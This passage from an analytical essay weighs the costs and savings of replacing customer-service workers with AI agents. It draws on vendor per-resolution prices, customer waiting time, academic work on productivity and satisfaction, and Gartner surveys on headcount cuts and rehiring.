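The $6 is an average that includes managers, buildings and software, most of which the company still pays for when there is one fewer contact. Salaries make up 60 to 70 percent of a typical centre's costs, so the company could perhaps stop spending $4 of the $6. That reduces the saving from $2.84 to $1.56. The company gets even this saving only if it employs fewer people, avoids hiring more, or gives the freed hours to work that it values.

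A manager can also misread the 20 percent. It might come from comparing escalated contacts with similar ones that workers handled from the start, but the AI agent leaves workers the harder problems. Suppose the contacts that escalate would have cost $9 each without the AI agent, and the rest $4.71, for the same average of $6. The escalated ones now cost 9 × 1.2 = $10.80, the average cost rises to $4.24, and the saving falls to $1.76. An extra departure rate of 0.59 percent would then cancel the saving.

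### What an AI resolution costs

A dollar is close to what vendors actually charge. Intercom charges $0.99 for each "outcome" that its AI agent, Fin, delivers over chat or e-mail, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. Most outcomes in customer support are resolutions, and Intercom does not charge when the customer asks for a person. If 30 percent of customers do so, the average attempt costs 69 cents. Zendesk, a competitor, charges $1.50 per resolution with an advance commitment and $2.00 without one, according to *Understanding Zendesk AI pricing*, a guide from eesel AI, another software seller. At the same escalation rate, that comes to $1.05 or $1.40 per attempt.

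A company can still pay for failures, because Intercom also charges when a customer leaves without asking for more help, which it assumes means the problem was resolved. It cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation, but not if the customer phones instead or gives up. When a company uses Fin, Intercom's AI agent, with another firm's help desk software, Intercom counts 24 hours of silence after Fin's last answer as a resolution. Intercom also charges $0.99 when the company has designed a procedure that ends by handing the customer to a worker, so the company pays for both Fin and the worker.

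The seller's price is only part of the cost of an AI agent. Clark's *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* lists other expenses, such as governance controls and the software that coordinates the agent and finds information for it. Someone also has to correct the help articles and check the agent's answers.

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, predicts that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, which is more than many offshore workers cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, AI sellers to stop subsidising their prices, and companies to automate more complex problems. At $3 per resolution and a 30 percent escalation rate, a company whose workers cost $6 per contact would save $1.74 per contact, while one whose offshore workers cost $3 would lose 18 cents.

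The forecast is far from certain, because sellers compete and some companies can run a model themselves. Nubank has tested a self-run model in place of OpenAI's. Javo, the sales AI, cost six cents per conversation to run. Complex support cases use more computing than a sales chat, but they could cost many times as much and still stay below $3.

### Costs that fall on customers

The company's accounts don't include its customers' time. Suppose customers normally wait four minutes for a worker and spend eight minutes with one, or 12 in total. With the AI agent, 70 percent finish in four minutes. The others spend four minutes with the AI agent, wait another four for a worker and then need 9.6 minutes with one, or 17.6 in total. The average falls to 8.1 minutes. If an hour of a customer's time is worth $20, the time saved is worth about $1.30 per contact.

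But the customers who escalate are worse off, and they usually have the harder problems. The average gain also depends on how many workers the company keeps. If it cuts so many that the wait grows to 20 minutes, the average customer spends 12.9 minutes, which is longer than before the company introduced the AI agent. Those who escalate spend nearly 34 minutes.

Customers who give up can even make a bad AI agent look profitable. If the Alibaba customer whose refund was 55 yuan short had left after the AI agent's answer, the contact would have been quick and cheap for the company, and the customer would have lost the 55 yuan. A company that counts only its own costs should at least check a sample of abandoned contacts for money it owes.

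Workers who lose their jobs also bear costs, such as months without pay. Some of their wages become savings for the company, but the time they spend looking for work is a loss to everyone.

### When productivity and satisfaction conflict

Researchers studied this trade-off long before AI agents. *Customer Satisfaction, Productivity, and Profitability* (Anderson, Fornell and Rust, 1997) sets out two opposing views. One is that satisfied customers can make a company more productive because it handles fewer complaints and returns. The other is that satisfying customers can take more work, which makes the company less productive.

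Their model predicts that productivity and customer satisfaction conflict more when satisfaction depends on customisation (how well the company adapts to each customer's needs) than when it depends on standardisation (how reliable and free of faults the product is). The conflict is worse if providing both is expensive. They argued that services fit this description more often than goods, and tested the idea with satisfaction data on companies in Sweden. When productivity rose, satisfaction tended to rise among companies that sold goods and fall among those that sold services.

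These correlations do not show that cutting labour caused the dissatisfaction. The distinction is still useful for deciding what to automate. Customers who ask about delivery dates all want the same thing, but resolving a disputed charge depends on what happened to that customer. An AI agent that can read a customer's records can provide some customisation at little cost, which weakens the conflict. Anderson and colleagues expected that information technology might improve both measures.

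*Optimizing Service Productivity* (Rust and Huang, 2012) treats productivity as something a company chooses, since using fewer workers lowers both costs and sales. In their model, profit rises with productivity up to a point and then falls, because the company loses more from worse service than it saves on labour.

The best level of automation is lower for companies with high prices or profit margins, because each lost sale costs them more. It is higher where wages are high, or where customers choose mainly on something other than service, such as convenience. Similarly, in the break-even calculation, a higher customer value favours less automation and a higher cost per contact handled by a worker favours more. The best level also rises as technology improves, so a company that was right to keep its workers in 2024 could be wrong to keep all of them now.

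Robert H. Smith School of Business (2012), part of the university where Rust worked, reported that large companies were on average about 9 percent too productive, and that most would earn more if they were less productive. Rust and Huang estimated the best level of sales per employee from the accounts of more than 700 service companies in 2002 and again in 2007. Their estimates imply that this level rose about 2.7-fold in five years, and technology can hardly have improved service that quickly. The 9 percent figure therefore deserves little weight, though the predicted directions are more believable.

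Their model also predicts that companies should use fewer workers in markets with little competition, because dissatisfied customers have few alternatives. That may maximise profit, but customers get worse service. A low departure rate is therefore weak evidence that customers are content.

### How a temporary shortage lowers the standard

Rust and Huang treat the level of service as a company's choice, but Rogelio Oliva and John Sterman described in 2001 how a company can drift into giving less. They used a model fitted to a lending centre at a British bank. When work piles up, employees spend less time on each customer. Managers see that the centre has coped, come to regard the shorter time as normal, and plan staffing around it, so the old standard does not return when demand eases.

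Suppose a centre serves 600 customers a day and gives each one 12 minutes, which takes 120 hours of work. In a busy month, 660 customers come each day, and workers cut the average to 10.9 minutes. Managers then plan for 600 customers at 10.9 minutes each and reduce staffing to 109 hours. When demand next rises to 660 a day, each customer gets only 9.9 minutes, 17 percent less than at the start, although nobody decided to reduce service time.

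Automation could make this worse. If it leaves workers with mostly hard problems, the normal time per contact should rise, as in the earlier case-mix example. Managers who keep the old target will think their workers are slow and press them to hurry. Customers with the hardest problems then get rushed service, and some of the apparent saving comes from the rushing rather than from the AI agent.

### Jobs lost for a small gain

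The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish two effects of automation on workers. Automation takes over tasks that people did, which reduces the demand for labour. It also lowers costs, which can raise demand for labour elsewhere as companies expand or customers spend what they save. When a machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces, the first effect is large and the second is small. They call such machines "so-so" technologies.

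In the original example, the AI agent saves $3.84 of worker time per contact and costs $1, so the company keeps about three-quarters of the labour saving. If each attempt cost $3 instead, the company would keep only 84 cents. It would still have reason to automate, even if its customers lost time worth more than 84 cents, leaving the company and its customers poorer overall. A cheap and capable AI agent is therefore better for the wider economy than a mediocre one that saves companies just enough to be worth adopting.

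### How many companies have cut jobs

Most companies have not made large cuts. In November, *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reported a Gartner survey of 275 service leaders, 21 percent of whom said their organisations had reduced headcount because of AI. Those organisations reduced it by an average of 16.7 percent over 18 months. If the others made no such cuts and every organisation counts equally, the average reduction across all of them is about 3.5 percent.

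A year earlier, Gartner (2025) found that 20 percent of 321 leaders had cut staff because of AI, and that 55 percent had kept staffing stable while serving more customers. With samples this small, we can't infer a trend from a one-point change. The organisations that did cut staff may also have made deeper cuts by the second survey.

Centres can cut jobs without layoffs. In the November report, 45 percent of leaders had frozen hiring and 39 percent were moving workers to other parts of the business, while 20 percent were using forced reductions. If 30 percent of a centre's workers leave each year, a complete hiring freeze would shrink it by 16.7 percent in about six months. Gartner (2026) reported in April that 63 percent of leaders were reducing headcount through attrition. Only 20 percent of the same 321 leaders had reduced staff because of AI, so many must have been reducing headcount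 for other reasons or had only begun to do so.

Spending is shifting to AI faster than jobs are. In a spring survey of 199 leaders, Gartner (2026) found that AI spending had risen by 38 percent while total service budgets had grown by 2 percent. Leaders were increasingly taking the difference from labour and overheads. These percentages do not show how much money has shifted, because a 38 percent rise in a small AI budget may be a small sum.

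In the November survey, 7 percent of organisations had rehired workers after earlier reductions, and 11 percent planned to within 18 months. Those reductions may have had causes other than AI, but if all the rehiring followed cuts made because of AI, a third of the organisations that made such cuts have taken some people back. An organisation counts as rehiring even if it takes back only one person in ten.

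In February, Gartner (2026) had predicted that half the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would rehire by 2027 for similar work under different job titles. Its analysts see the November figures as early support. The prediction is hard to check, since a company may hire people under new titles because the work has changed. Gartner also sells advice to the managers it surveys, and their answers show only what they believe or are willing to report about their organisations.

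### What national satisfaction figures can show

If AI were ruining customer service everywhere, national surveys might show it, but results for the United States are mixed. ACSI's *The American Customer Satisfaction Index* (2026) reports that satisfaction fell in the second quarter by more than in any other period this century except the pandemic, and that complaints reached a record. HomePage News' *ACSI* (2026) gives the score as 76.1 out of 100, down from 78 in 2024. But Forrester (2026) found that more American and Canadian brands' net promoter scores had risen than fallen. Despite its headline, SHRM's *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* also reports a three-point rise in consumer satisfaction, to 79 percent.

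In Britain, The Institute of Customer Service (2026) put satisfaction at 78.3 in July, up one point in a year. The British and American indices use different surveys, so their levels are not comparable, but they moved in opposite directions while companies in both countries were adopting AI.

None of these figures can isolate AI's effect, because customers also react to prices, products and deliveries. Figures for individual industries are no clearer. ACSI (2026) reports that AI tools are making banks more efficient and supporting higher satisfaction in digital channels, but the overall score for banks stayed at 80. A useful study would randomly assign a company's customers to an AI agent or a worker and compare how many in each group leave over at least a year.

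The follow-up has to be long because unhappy customers often cannot leave at once. ACSI (2026) warned in February of "pent-up customer defection", meaning that people put up with poor service while switching is difficult and leave when it becomes easier. This is a forecast from an organisation whose business is measuring satisfaction, but the mechanism makes sense. A three-month test could show no extra departures among customers with annual contracts, even if many of them later leave at renewal.

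### When to cut and when to wait

The case for cutting jobs is strong where an AI agent has been shown to work well. At a million contacts a year, the saving in the original example is $2.84 million, and competition may force the company to pass some of it on to customers in lower prices. Many customers would accept slightly less sympathetic service in return for a cheaper product and an immediate answer. Both of T-Tech's trials showed large savings in worker time and no sign that experts thought the service was worse. Keeping workers whose tasks are no longer needed also uses money that could pay for longer opening hours or better training for the remaining staff.

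The case against replacing workers is strongest when companies cut jobs based on a forecast. Commonwealth Bank admitted that it had misjudged its workload, and in the queueing example, a modest error multiplied customers' waits. Departing workers also take knowledge with them, which matters more as the remaining problems get harder. Demand for human service may rise too. Gartner (2026) found that 87 percent of customers think companies that use generative AI for service must offer access to a person, and in January it forecast that new rules would increase the volume of human service by 30 percent by 2028. If escalations rose by that proportion, from 30 to 39 percent, the saving per contact would fall from $2.84 to $2.19.

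How long to wait depends on how likely the cut is to be a mistake and how much a mistake would cost. Suppose a company is considering cutting ten jobs that each cost $40,000 a year. Testing the AI agent for another six months costs $200,000 in wages if the workers turn out to be unnecessary. Cutting now costs $600,000 in recruitment, training and lost customers if they turn out to be needed. With p as the chance that they are needed, the two expected losses are equal when

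(1 − p) × 200,000 = p × 600,000,

which gives p = 0.25. A company that is 90 percent sure should cut now, since waiting has an expected cost of $180,000 and cutting has one of $60,000. A company that is only 60 percent sure should wait. It can meanwhile leave vacancies unfilled, which captures some of the saving without dismissing anyone, provided that it checks whether queues are growing and keeps hiring for the teams that handle the hardest contacts.
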